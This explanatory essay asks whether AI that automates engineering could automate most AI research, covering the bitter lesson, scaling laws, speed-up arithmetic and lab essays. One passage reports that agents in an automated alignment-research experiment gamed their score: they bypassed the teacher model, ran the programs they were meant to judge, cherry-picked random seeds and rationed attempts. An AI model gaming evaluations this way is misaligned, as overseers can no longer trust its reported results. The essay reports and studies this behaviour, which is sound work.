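# The bitter lesson, scaling, and whether automating engineering automates AI research

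## What the bitter lesson says, and the further claims built on it

Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, now leave much of their programming to the models. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that some research staff at leading labs delegate all of their coding. At Anthropic, the share of approved code written by AI systems rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. If an AI system wrote and ran all of a lab's code, how much of the lab's research could it do?

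Many people inside the labs would say that AI that can do the engineering can do most of AI research. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and 17 of them described a path on which AI systems first help with programming and later do research on their own. One, a scientist at a frontier lab, said that a model really good at coding is "almost already very good at ML [machine learning] R&D". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) extends the trend to a system that designs and develops its own successor. The company calls this recursive self-improvement and does not regard it as inevitable.

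That answer rests on the belief that AI progress comes mainly from more compute (processing power), more data and the engineering that puts both to use, with new algorithms playing a small part. People who hold this scaling-centred view tend to cite a short 2019 essay, "The Bitter Lesson", and the fitted curves known as scaling laws. Both are good evidence for some claims, but neither shows that a system able to do the engineering can do most of the research.

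### Sutton's essay

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation eventually outperform methods with human knowledge built in, and by a large margin. Sutton is a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward. He calls the lesson bitter because researchers keep building what they know about a problem into their programs, and this helps for a while, but then cruder programs that use more computation do better.

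His cases come from four fields. In chess, the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had been encoding the game's special structure. Go programs succeeded some 20 years later by combining large-scale search with self-play, in which a program learns how good each position is by playing against itself. In speech recognition, a 1970s competition sponsored by the US defence research agency DARPA included programs built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. They lost to statistical models that used less of that knowledge and much more computation, and neural networks have since moved further in the same direction. Early computer vision programs looked for edges and for shapes like cylinders. Modern networks build in little more than convolution (applying the same filter all over an image) and a few invariances,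 and they perform much better.

Sutton's explanation is that the cost of a unit of computation keeps falling exponentially. The available computers hardly change during a single research project, so a researcher who wants a result soon has few options besides adding knowledge by hand. Over a slightly longer period, far more computation becomes available. The hand-built knowledge then hinders progress because it complicates the program and took time away from developing methods that could use the new machines. Sutton advises researchers to work on search and learning, the two kinds of method that seem to improve without limit as computation grows, and to build in only what he calls meta-methods, which find the structure of a problem automatically.

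Search and learning are themselves algorithms, however, and people had to invent them. When Sutton sums up the cases of games and speech he credits two events: massive computation became available, and somebody found a means to put it to good use. Finding the means is algorithmic research. What he argues against is built-in knowledge of the domain, the phonemes and the pawn structures. A researcher who devises a learning method that gets more out of each unit of computation is following his advice, and he nowhere ranks that contribution below the purchase of more computers. (Sutton himself later turned critic of the large language models that the labs build.)

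The history is also messier than Sutton's summary of it. Michael Nielsen, who describes himself as a non-expert outsider, points out in his notes on the essay that Deep Blue, the 1997 chess program, examined roughly 200 million positions per second and also judged them by about 8,000 features, many of which came from expert knowledge of chess. One of these, which measured how much a pawn blocks a rook's control of a file, was critical in the second game against Kasparov. DeepMind's AlphaZero later mastered chess from the rules alone, as Sutton would expect. But Nielsen guesses, admittedly without evidence, that the same approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997. He also complains that when Sutton says general methods "ultimately" prove best, this could mean in five years or a hundred. The complaint seems right, and it matters for forecasts of how soon AI will take over AI research.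 These usually concern the next few years, and Sutton's lesson doesn't establish which methods will do best over so short a period.

A stronger claim, "the scaling hypothesis", developed alongside the lesson. It holds that simple learning algorithms on large, simple neural networks will become powerful as the networks grow. Sutton's lesson concerns which kind of method wins, and the scaling hypothesis adds that researchers already have that method and mostly need more computation. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer whom Nielsen quotes, described OpenAI as making a startup's bet on the hypothesis. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, had put a similar view in a 2017 memo.

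### Scaling laws

The main support for that addition comes from scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict how a model's error falls as compute, data or model size grows. A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and its loss measures how bad the predictions are. In a common form, the law for compute is

L(C) = E + kC^(−α)

where L is the loss, C is the compute that goes into training, and E, k and α are constants that researchers estimate from many training runs. E is a floor. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model would make errors, and Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, call this part the irreducible loss. The rest, kC^(−α), is the reducible loss, and α sets how fast it shrinks.

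If α = 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a reduction of about 11%. Each further tenfold increase removes about 11% of what remains. The reducible loss falls predictably, but halving it requires 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) found that the loss of language models falls as a power law in model size, data and compute, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) found from experiments on over 400 models that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. Chinchilla, a model trained this way, beat Gopher, which was four times its size and was trained with the same amount of compute.

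The worked example uses the exponent that Kaplan and colleagues measured for compute. They fitted no floor to the loss, and Henighan and colleagues, who report an exponent of 0.048, could not yet estimate a floor for language. Hoffmann and colleagues did fit one, at a loss of 1.69, with separate exponents of 0.34 for model size and 0.28 for data. If a lab divides its compute optimally between the two, those figures imply an exponent of about 0.15 for compute, so ten times the compute removes about 30% of the reducible loss, which is the part above the floor. This is closer to the 11% from Kaplan's exponent than it looks, because without a floor the 11% comes off the whole loss. At a total loss of 2.5, for example, the reducible part is 0.81, and 30% of that is about a tenth of the total. The constants deserve some caution. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, disputes the confidence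 intervals that Hoffmann and colleagues gave, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats a scaling law as a local empirical fit, since different experimental regimes can have different slopes.

The constants k and α in each fit also describe only one method, meaning a particular kind of network trained in a particular way. A better method has a lower curve. With α at 0.05, a method whose k is just 3.4% lower reaches any given reducible loss with half the compute. When α is smaller, added compute reduces the loss more slowly, so the same percentage reduction in k saves more compute.

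### Four claims that people run together

Arguments about automating AI research often slide between four claims:

1. General methods beat built-in knowledge.
2. Performance improves predictably with scale.
3. Compute, data and engineering explain most past progress.
4. Most of the work of AI research is engineering.

Each of these claims can be true while the next is false. General methods could beat built-in knowledge without anyone being able to predict performance from scale. Sutton's cases look more like sudden jumps than steady progress. Computers beat the world chess champion in 1997 but took another 20 years to master Go, even as computation kept getting cheaper. If language models had also improved in leaps, each following a new way of using computation, the bitter lesson would still hold, but there would be no scaling laws. The existing laws predict loss, and Kaplan and colleagues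 left open whether lower loss would bring better performance on the language tasks people care about. They warned that smooth improvement in loss may hide what look like qualitative changes in capability.

A predictable curve also doesn't show that compute and data account for most past progress. Kaplan and colleagues compared Transformers, the type of network behind most of today's language models, with an older type, the LSTM, on the same training text. The LSTMs predicted tokens early in a passage as well as the Transformers did but fell behind on later ones. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) fits separate power laws to different kinds of language model and compares their exponents and the constant-factor gaps between them. So each method can have its own smooth curve, and a decade of progress combines movement along the curves, from more compute and data, with jumps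 between them, from new methods. Kaplan and colleagues do supply some evidence for the scaling-centred side: among Transformers of equal size, the ratio of width to depth could vary by a factor of 40 with only a slight effect on the loss. Adjusting the shape of a given design therefore seems to make little difference, but this result doesn't show how much a different design would help.

Even if compute, data and engineering explain most past progress, engineering might not be most of the work of research, because what produced the gains can differ from what the staff had to do. Nine-tenths of a lab's gains could come from larger clusters of chips, and the lab might still need most of its researchers to decide what to run on them.

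### Engineering and research taste

Judging the claim about work requires separating engineering from research taste. In AI development, engineering covers writing code, building infrastructure, running and debugging training, and carrying out experiments that someone has already specified. Research taste is skill at choosing problems and experiments, judging results, and knowing when to drop an approach.

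The two scaling studies of language models illustrate the difference. For a tenfold increase in compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended in 2020 making the model 5.5 times as large and using 1.8 times as much training text, while Hoffmann and colleagues later recommended increasing both about 3.2 times. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to the earlier team's use of one learning-rate schedule (the plan for shrinking the adjustments to a model as training goes on) for every model, which made short training runs look worse than they would have with a schedule of the right length. An AI system that ran the 2020 experiments exactly as specified, without a bug, would have reached the same conclusion. The field acted on that conclusion for about two years, building ever larger models and training most of them on roughly 300 billion tokens.

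*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures part of research taste separately from engineering. The model under test proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a second AI system, the same in every run, writes and runs the code. There are eight tasks, on subjects such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models, each with a budget of 40 hours on a single Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip. At least two human experts attempted each task under the same budget, and the models were compared with the best human attempt. The strongest model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as the experts, though the 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. Having a second system write the code does not seem to have distorted the scores, since an earlier model, Opus 4.8, did about equally well when it wrote its own.

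So people are no longer the only ones with skill at designing experiments. The experts still had some better habits. The strongest of them began by measuring how much scores varied between repeated runs and then discarded any gain smaller than that, whereas Fable 5.1, another leading Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. Jaffe and Sherburn also don't test the choice of which problem to work on, and their tasks come with quick, clean scores that frontier research seldom offers. When they withheld the scoring function on four of the tasks, the two models they tested became roughly half as efficient, though four tasks are too few for the drop to be statistically significant. They also had an AI model sort 540 of the submissions by novelty, and it found none with a structural component new to the literature. The human experts' submissions contained no such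 component either, so the cause may lie in the tasks rather than the models.

The argument for automation depends on the claim that most of the work is engineering, but not on the other three claims. If new algorithms have driven most progress, but researchers find them by trying thousands of variants and keeping what works, then a system that could code and run the variants cheaply would automate much of the search for ideas too. Sutton's closing advice that the search for good approximations should be "by our methods, not by us" is consistent with this. If instead scale has driven nearly all progress, the human work left in a lab may consist almost wholly of judgements about what to scale, and even a perfect automated programmer would not take over that work.

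The word "most" also matters, because the remaining work limits the speedup. If engineering took 90% of a project's time and an AI system made it instantaneous, the project would finish ten times sooner, and better code could not speed it up further. Anthropic reports that AI systems wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, but in August they completed 26% of its R&D work with only high-level human supervision, according to company figures that Chan and colleagues cite. The two percentages count different things, so the gap between them doesn't measure research taste, and some of the work that people still supervise closely may be engineering. Chan and colleagues list hard-to-automate tasks as one of four frictions that could slow an AI-driven acceleration of AI research. They say the field lacks empirical data on which tasks will stay hard to automate and how much those tasks would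 limit the acceleration.

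## The case that automating engineering automates most of AI research

In his 2017 memo "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", Dario Amodei meant the hypothesis to cover robotics, reasoning and game playing, which researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind were then treating as separate problems. He restated it in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, and said that he still held it. He said that cleverness "doesn't matter very much", and neither does the conviction that each problem needs a new method.

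As he remembers the list, seven things do matter. The first four are raw compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, and the length of training. The fifth is an objective function, the score that training pushes a model to improve. It has to remain useful at any scale, as do predicting the next token and earning a reward for reaching a goal. The last two, normalisation and conditioning, keep the numbers inside a large network stable enough for training to run smoothly.

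This list gives ideas a larger role than the remark about cleverness does. People had to devise the objectives and normalisation methods, and choosing data takes judgement. According to Amodei, GPT-1, an early OpenAI language model, learned from a narrow body of literary text and generalised poorly. GPT-2 learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and it began to handle tasks it had not been trained on. Someone had to work out that GPT-1 needed broader data. But Amodei denies that labs need a steady supply of such ideas. Once a lab has a good objective and a stable network, he expects most of the gains to come from more compute and data.

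Since 2017 labs have added a phase of reinforcement learning after the training on text, and Amodei reports the same regularity there. Scores on maths contests rise with the logarithm of training time, and Anthropic sees this on a wide variety of other tasks. Patel objected that he knew of no public scaling law for this phase, and asked why companies build environments to teach models to use spreadsheets and web browsers if the models can learn as they work. Amodei answered that reinforcement learning needs a broad range of tasks for the same reason that language models needed broad text before they generalised. The analogy is plausible, though Patel's listeners had only Amodei's word for the results on other tasks.

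On this view, some apparent research problems are engineering problems. For example, Patel pointed out to Amodei that models can't build up months of experience in a job as an employee does. Amodei thought longer context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once) might make up for much of this. Patel doubted that labs could extend them that far, and Amodei replied, "This isn't a research problem." He said the difficulty is in training on longer texts and finding enough memory to run models on them. If most of the remaining obstacles are like this one, a system that can do the engineering can remove them.

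### Scaling, breaking and fixing

Amodei's hypothesis concerns what makes models better. In *Automating AI Research*, a May 2026 issue of his newsletter, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes what researchers do day to day. He writes that people occasionally have an idea that changes the field, such as the Transformer or the mixture-of-experts model, which saves compute by sending each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. Mostly, though, people take a system that works, scale up some part of it, see what breaks, find the engineering fix, and scale it again. "Very little of this requires extremely out-of-leftfield insights", he writes, and he calls much of it "meat and potatoes" engineering.

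Amodei's example of long contexts fits this description. When a lab lengthens the texts that a model handles, the intermediate values no longer fit in the chips' memory. Engineers then find a way to move those values around so that the lab can lengthen the texts again.

Clark adds that much other research is running an existing experiment with different parameters. Intuition helps a researcher pick which parameters to vary, but a program can do this too. Early neural architecture search systems, for example, tried many network designs automatically. He also observes that much of a researcher's work consists of tasks that take a few hours, such as cleaning data or launching experiments, and that current models can work alone for that long. He concludes that even fairly uncreative AI systems could probably improve themselves, though more slowly than systems with original ideas.

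Clark's loop is weakest at the step of seeing what breaks. A crashed training run is obvious, but the flaw that Hoffmann and colleagues found in the earlier scaling laws caused no failures. The models trained normally but were worse than they could have been for the compute. A system that repairs failures will not find such a flaw unless someone, or the system itself, checks whether a run that looks normal could have gone better.

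### Anthropic's reply to the obvious objection

In June 2026 Clark and Marina Favaro set out the same picture for Anthropic in *When AI builds itself* and answered an objection. People at the company still choose which problems to work on. A critic could say that this choice matters most, and that without the judgement to make it, Claude (Anthropic's model) would be a capable assistant but could not drive AI progress on its own.

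Clark and Favaro concede that nobody knows whether today's training methods can produce such judgement, but they argue that progress rarely depends on it. Ideas as big as the Transformer come years apart, and in between, people scale things up and fix them, which Claude now does very well. They write that large-scale research progress is "mostly a function of tools and resources", because these determine how many experiments a lab can run and how soon it sees the results.

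The essay then describes two possible outcomes. In the conservative one, Claude never acquires good research taste. People spend most of their time setting directions, a "single-digit fraction of work", while Claude does the rest, and each person steers far more work than before. In the less conservative one, models eventually acquire taste, as they acquired the ability to explain why a joke is funny. The essay supports this second possibility with early and admittedly narrow signs that Claude's research judgement is improving.

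The reply is weaker than it seems, because how rarely breakthroughs happen doesn't determine how much each one contributes. A lab could spend 99 days out of 100 on scaling and repairs and still get most of its gains from an idea it had on the remaining day. Clark and Favaro themselves acknowledge that progress could stall until someone finds an architecture to replace the Transformer, although they think this is unlikely. And the resources they mention include compute, which an automated programmer can use more efficiently but cannot manufacture.

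The agreement among these sources is also weaker evidence than agreement among three independent sources would be. Amodei runs Anthropic, which Clark co-founded. Clark also contributed to both essays, which use the same examples of breakthroughs and the same Edison saying about inspiration and perspiration.

### The premises

None of the three sets the argument out step by step. It needs roughly these premises:

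1. Between rare breakthroughs, AI improves because people scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. This fails if the breakthroughs account for most of the gains, or if many of the small fixes are themselves new ideas.
2. Nearly all the labour in that cycle is engineering. This fails if the hard part is noticing flaws that cause no visible failure, or choosing which of many possible fixes to test.
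3. AI systems can do the engineering well enough that people needn't redo it. This fails if checking the work takes about as much human time as the models save.
4. Setting directions takes a small share of human effort and will still do so when everything else is fast, or else AI systems will learn to do it. This fails if good directions become the scarce thing once experiments are easy to run.
5. Human labour limits the pace of research. This fails if researchers spend their time waiting for chips.

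If this argument is right, a system that can do the engineering could do most of the work of AI research and make it much faster.

The claim about the models' engineering ability has the best support. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) judge from public evidence that the leading companies have nearly finished handing the execution of research work to AI agents. They also find that the handover is least advanced in decision-making, and that people still set the higher-level directions. So the argument now depends mostly on the other four premises, which better coding models would do little to confirm.

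### Three versions of the claim

People who accept the argument in outline disagree about how far it goes. The boldest version, which a frontier-lab scientist put to Field and colleagues, is that a good coder is already nearly a good researcher. That would be true only if research required almost nothing beyond getting the code to work. The TasteVal results count against it, since a leading Anthropic model seldom repeated an experiment with a different random seed, a lapse of judgement that a model can make even when it writes excellent code.

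A more cautious version of the argument is that engineering alone would keep AI improving, only more slowly. Clark takes this position on uncreative systems, and it is also Anthropic's conservative reading. It doesn't depend on models acquiring taste, but the supply of improvements that need no new idea has to last. If the Transformer has limits that scaling and repair can't overcome, a lab with perfect engineering would reach them sooner and then have to wait for a new idea.

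The remaining version is a forecast that models will learn research taste as labs scale them up. Amodei is confident that models will master tasks whose results can be checked, and he expects end-to-end coding within a year or two. His one fundamental doubt, which he calls small, is about tasks that are hard to check, such as making a basic scientific discovery or writing a novel. He says that training on checkable tasks already improves performance on these harder-to-check ones.

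Research taste seems to fall partly on each side of Amodei's line. A lab may know by the evening whether an experiment was a good choice, so it can collect many such judgments and train models on them, but it may need years to judge a research programme, and each programme yields only one judgment. This suggests that models will become good at choosing experiments well before choosing problems, unless the first skill carries over to the second.

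Clark's forecast depends on this last version. He puts the chance that an AI system could train its own successor with no human involvement at about 60% by the end of 2028, but only 30% by 2027, because he thinks research requires some creativity that AI systems haven't yet clearly shown. If it hasn't happened by the end of 2028, he would conclude that the current approach has a fundamental deficiency and that people will have to invent something to get past it. So Clark thinks engineering is enough to keep AI advancing, but he doesn't expect it to be enough to take people out of the process.

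### What partial automation would gain

If people keep setting directions, simple arithmetic limits the gain. Suppose that AI systems take over a share p of the human work in a project and do it s times as fast, while the rest takes as long as before. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

By Amdahl's law, the work that isn't sped up limits how much faster a whole project can go. If a project needs 100 days of human work, 90 of them engineering, and the engineering becomes 50 times faster, those 90 days shrink to 1.8. The other 10 days remain, so the project takes 11.8 days, which is about 8.5 times faster. Even instantaneous engineering would make it only 10 times faster.

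| Share of human work automated | Speed-up if that share goes 10 times faster | 50 times faster | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 14.5 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 33.6 | 100 |

Once AI systems do their share of the work quickly, giving them a larger share speeds up research much more than making them faster. If AI does 90% of the work at 50 times the original speed, the overall speed-up is 8.5 times. Making the AI instantaneous would raise that to 10, while automating half of the remaining work, also at 50 times the speed, would raise it to 14.5. As Pistillo and colleagues point out, each further step in automation brings a larger speed-up than the last, so holding back puts a company at a growing disadvantage to its competitors. A lab that has automated its engineering has a strong incentive to automate the judgements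 too, whether or not its models are good at them.

The formula also casts doubt on the claim, in Anthropic's conservative reading, that even a Claude without research taste implies "compounding acceleration". If setting directions is 5% of the work and people keep doing it, research can go at most 20 times faster. At 9%, the limit is about 11 times. The speed-up can grow as models improve, but it levels off near the limit. It can keep compounding only if the human share keeps shrinking, which requires models to take over some of the judgement. A lasting tenfold speed-up would still be enormous, since a year's work would take about five weeks.

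Amodei's estimate of the gain was much smaller when Patel interviewed him. He guessed that coding models gave his company a total speed-up of 15% to 20%, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier, even though he said the models already wrote 90% of its lines of code. By the formula, a lab would get a 20% speed-up if just one-sixth of its work became instantaneous. Amodei sees no contradiction, because he regards lines of code as a very weak measure. Software engineers also set up computing clusters, test features and write memos, and he expects the gain to snowball as models take over those tasks.

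This arithmetic counts human time and assumes that it is the scarce input. Some evidence supports the assumption. Anthropic reports, in a figure that Pistillo and colleagues cite, that Claude spends about 80% of the time in its working sessions waiting for a person to respond. But if half of a project's calendar time went on training runs that nobody could speed up, the 8.5-fold gain in human work would make the project only about 1.8 times faster. Clark and Favaro acknowledge that an experiment still uses compute even when it takes almost no human time.

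The arithmetic also holds only if the human share stays fixed, and automation can raise or lower it. Anthropic found that people couldn't review code as fast as Claude wrote it, and that staff working with strong models came up with far more ideas than the company could pursue. If people spent five days checking the models' output, on top of the ten they still work in the example above, the speed-up would fall from 8.5 to about 6. But a lab that can run experiments cheaply may no longer need to choose them so carefully. The ten days people spend on judgement would then shrink, and the maximum speed-up would rise above ten.

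### Search in place of taste

That second possibility applies the bitter lesson to research itself. An experienced researcher's sense of what will work narrows the experiments worth trying, much as hand-written chess knowledge narrowed the moves worth examining. If the lesson holds here too, a system that tries far more things and keeps what works will eventually do better. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) argues that if today's models lack taste, as critics say, "the sheer volume of ideas might compensate", and that models that run experiments cheaply might find by brute force what a researcher with excellent taste would have found.

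The experiment behind this claim concerned weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. It stands in for the problem of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is the share of the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (trained student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, scores methods for training a strong student model with a weaker model as its teacher. A score of 0 means the student does no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as the same student trained on correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23 on a set of chat tasks. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing results on a forum. They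 reached 0.97 within five days, after 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000.

Two details support the idea that search can substitute for taste. The agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail, and that a team relying on its own judgement might never have tried. The agents also did worse when the researchers prescribed a workflow (propose ideas, write a plan, then write the code) than when left alone. This looks like Sutton's lesson on a small scale, since imposing human knowledge of how to do research made the agents less effective.

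The researchers' judgement did help in one respect, because they gave each agent a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as trying interpretability tools (methods for examining a model's internal workings) or reweighting the training data. Without these hints the agents soon settled on a few approaches and made much less progress, though they still scored almost three times as high as the people had. The comparison with people was also uneven, since two researchers tuned existing methods for a week, while the agents put in 800 hours and could submit unlimited attempts for scoring. It shows that search can beat a modest human effort on this problem, but not that it beats someone with good taste and the same resources.

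A search like this needs evaluations that take little compute and give reliable results. Chess and Go, two of Sutton's main cases, meet both requirements, because a program can play millions of games against itself and the rules determine the result of each. Wen and colleagues had to create similar conditions, so they picked a problem with a single numerical score and models so small that each fine-tuning run took less than two hours. A lab can't try thousands of variants of its largest training run, so it has to search with small models and hope that the results carry over to large ones.

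In this case they carried over only partly. On tasks the agents hadn't worked on, their best method scored 0.94 in maths and 0.47 in coding, while another scored 0.75 in maths but made the coding results worse. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they set this trial up poorly. They also say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents were using.

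Reliable measurement matters more as the search grows, because choosing the highest score favors lucky errors as well as good ideas. Suppose a lab tests 1,000 variants once each, all just as good as the original, and chance makes their scores vary in a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. The top scorer will look, on average, about 3.2 points better than it is. With only ten variants, the overestimate would be about 1.5 points. Repeated tests and fresh data can correct this error, but each trial then takes more resources.

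Agents can also exploit a score deliberately. On the maths tasks, one of Anthropic's agents found that the most common answer was usually right, and told the student model to pick that answer and ignore the teacher. On the coding tasks, another ran the programs it was supposed to judge. Agents also cherry-picked lucky random seeds. The researchers detected these tricks and disqualified the entries. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours. With a looser limit, the agents just rationed their attempts.

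Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in this kind of research moves from proposing and running ideas to designing evaluations. Someone still has to find a measure that agents can improve while still serving the real aim, which takes research taste. But one good measure can guide thousands of experiments, so each discovery would require far fewer human judgements. If a problem has a good measure, search could therefore raise the limits in the table above a long way, though some human involvement would still be needed.

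It is unclear how many research problems have results that are easy to measure. In a follow-up paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents ten faults in models' behaviour to reduce, such as deception and flattery of the user. The best methods reduced them significantly while largely preserving general ability. However, the researchers chose faults that public benchmarks already measure, and Anthropic, in its summary of the work, calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging". Research on making models more capable is probably an easier case, because loss and test scores are readily available. The argument from search is strongest for that research and weakest for the open-ended choice of what a lab should try to build next.

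### Disagreement within and around the labs

People who make this case differ over how far the evidence goes. Clark thinks AI can already automate a vast part, and perhaps all, of AI engineering. But he writes that "it is not yet clear how much of AI research it can automate", because some research may require skills other than engineering.

Herbie Bradley, an AI researcher who writes about automated research, replied to Clark that models seem likely to take over the work of junior research scientists but not taste, creativity, or setting a coherent long-term agenda, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. He also thinks software engineering as a whole reaches higher levels of skill and complexity than AI research in the narrow sense. If he is right, models could master most of a lab's work before they master programming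 in general, but would still lack the abilities that matter most to the lab's long-term direction.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) give algorithms a larger role. They expect the current approach to AI to continue, and they cite Sutton in support. They also quote the roboticist Hans Moravec, who observed in 1998 that the performance of AI machines tends to improve at the same pace that researchers get faster hardware. But they list algorithmic efficiency beside compute and data as one of three things that have driven progress, and call algorithmic innovation a "force multiplier" on the other two. If a lab uses four times the compute and methods that are twice as efficient, it gets the effect of eight times the compute, so the whole gain can't be credited to either input alone.

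Shah and colleagues nevertheless find it plausible that automated research could set off accelerating progress. They base this on models of economic growth in which AI systems do research that makes it possible to run more and better AI systems, which then do more research. One can therefore expect an acceleration and still believe that cleverness matters. But the AI systems in that loop have to improve algorithms as well as run code, and Shah and colleagues don't claim that engineering skill would be enough for that.

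## The case that progress depends on new ideas

Critics of the scaling-centred view think that today's models lack an ability that people have, and that nobody knows how to engineer it into them. If they are right, a lab with perfect automated engineers would keep improving a design that can't provide that ability. The dispute dates from Sutton's 2019 essay, though its terms have changed since then.

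### Two replies from 2019

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot, replied to Sutton within a week. *A Better Lesson* (2019) argued that researchers were still building their own ingenuity into AI systems, but in less visible places. His main example was the convolutional network. People designed its front end to recognise an object anywhere in a picture, and Brooks thought that making a network learn this from data would require many orders of magnitude more computation. People also chose the rest of the architecture and the training regime, and chip designers were starting to tailor hardware to particular networks.

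Brooks made the same point about data. One network trained for driving misclassified a stop sign with some tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. No person would do this, he wrote, because stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. But the colour of an object is related in a complicated way to the pixels in a camera image, and the network had not learned that relation from tens of millions of pictures. A team could collect and label a better set of pictures, but Brooks considers that another way of building in human knowledge. He called not counting that work "sleight of hand".

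Brooks's example of convolution has held up poorly. In 2020 researchers introduced the Vision Transformer, which cuts an image into patches and lets each patch use information from every other. Nottingham recounts in *The Bitter Lesson, six years on* that it matched the state of the art without convolution once it had more than 300 million training images. Brooks also thought the cost of computation would make the approach unsustainable, but companies have since paid it. Dubach, in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (2026), puts the industry's total investment in scaling at over a trillion dollars. Brooks's point about data has held up better, because people still had to gather the 300 million images.

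Max Welling's reply, *Do we still need models or just more data and compute?* (April 2019), focused on the supply of data. Welling argued that researchers can rely on data when they have enough of it, but need human knowledge to fill the gap when they don't. Go is an easy case because a program can generate as many games as it needs, whereas a self-driving car must handle events that are rare in its training data. Nielsen quotes two physicists who work with machine learning and hold similar views. Kyle Cranmer says that some problems in lattice field theory, a way of calculating how particles behave on a grid, are nearly hopeless for ordinary deep learning but become tractable when researchers build the symmetries of the physics into the network. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind suggests that the bitter lesson applies mostly where people's knowledge is weak or hard to put into mathematics.

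Both replies count against the idea that computation alone produces progress, but much less against the claim that engineering produces most of it. Collecting and labelling data or trying out architectures takes ingenuity, but Clark would call a lot of this work engineering, and AI systems already do some of it. To show that automated engineers would stop making progress, a critic has to name something that this kind of work can't produce.

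### What the current critics think is missing

Sutton criticizes language models for the opposite reason to Brooks. He thinks they contain too much human knowledge. In September 2025 he told Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, that they are a way of using massive computation but "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge", because they learn from what people have written. He expects them to run out of text and then lose to systems that get their own data by acting and seeing what happens. His lesson would then apply to language models as it did to hand-written chess programs.

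Sutton would object even if the text never ran out. A language model learns what a person would say next, and he thinks this differs from learning what the world will do in response to an action. After release, its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay the same whatever happens to it. Patel proposed a compromise in which text gives the model a sensible starting point and it then trains on experience. Sutton agreed that nothing rules this out in principle, but said that in practice researchers who start from human knowledge get locked into it, and people with more scalable methods overtake them. His argument rests on the field's track record. When Patel asked whether the bitter lesson would still apply once AI systems do the research, Sutton said it was an observation about 70 years of history that might not hold for the next 70.

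By 2026 Sutton had founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), he restated the lesson in a way that is hard to reconcile with the scaling-centred reading: "You need fancy algorithms, but you want fancy algorithms that will scale with computation."

Javed says in the same interview that continual learning, the ability to go on learning after release, is "absolutely an algorithmic gap". Updating a whole model on a single new example damages what it learned earlier, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Some companies avoid this by pooling data from many users and updating on the whole batch, but that can't teach one copy of the model the particulars of one job. Sutton proposes giving each weight its own learning rate, which the system learns, so that most weights barely move when a new example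 arrives. His algorithm also keeps adding new units with random weights, because a network otherwise loses the variety it started with. Javed doubts that a lab could apply such methods to an existing model, and thinks it would have to train a new one from scratch.

Amodei, from the scaling-centred camp, thinks that longer contexts might close much of this gap, and he regards lengthening them as an engineering job. Sutton, one of the critics, doesn't count text in a context window as learning, because the weights never change. Which of them is right about AI research depends on whether a model that can consult a long record of its work performs as well as one that has absorbed the record into its weights.

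Ilya Sutskever accepts more of the scaling story than Sutton does. He co-wrote the 2012 paper on AlexNet, the image network that helped start the deep learning boom, and was OpenAI's chief scientist until 2024. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever*, that 2012 to 2020 was an age of research, that 2020 to 2025 was an age of scaling, and that the field was now going back to research, "just with big computers". Companies liked to scale pre-training, the phase in which a model learns from text, because they knew what they would get for their money. But the supply of text is finite, and Sutskever doesn't believe that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything.

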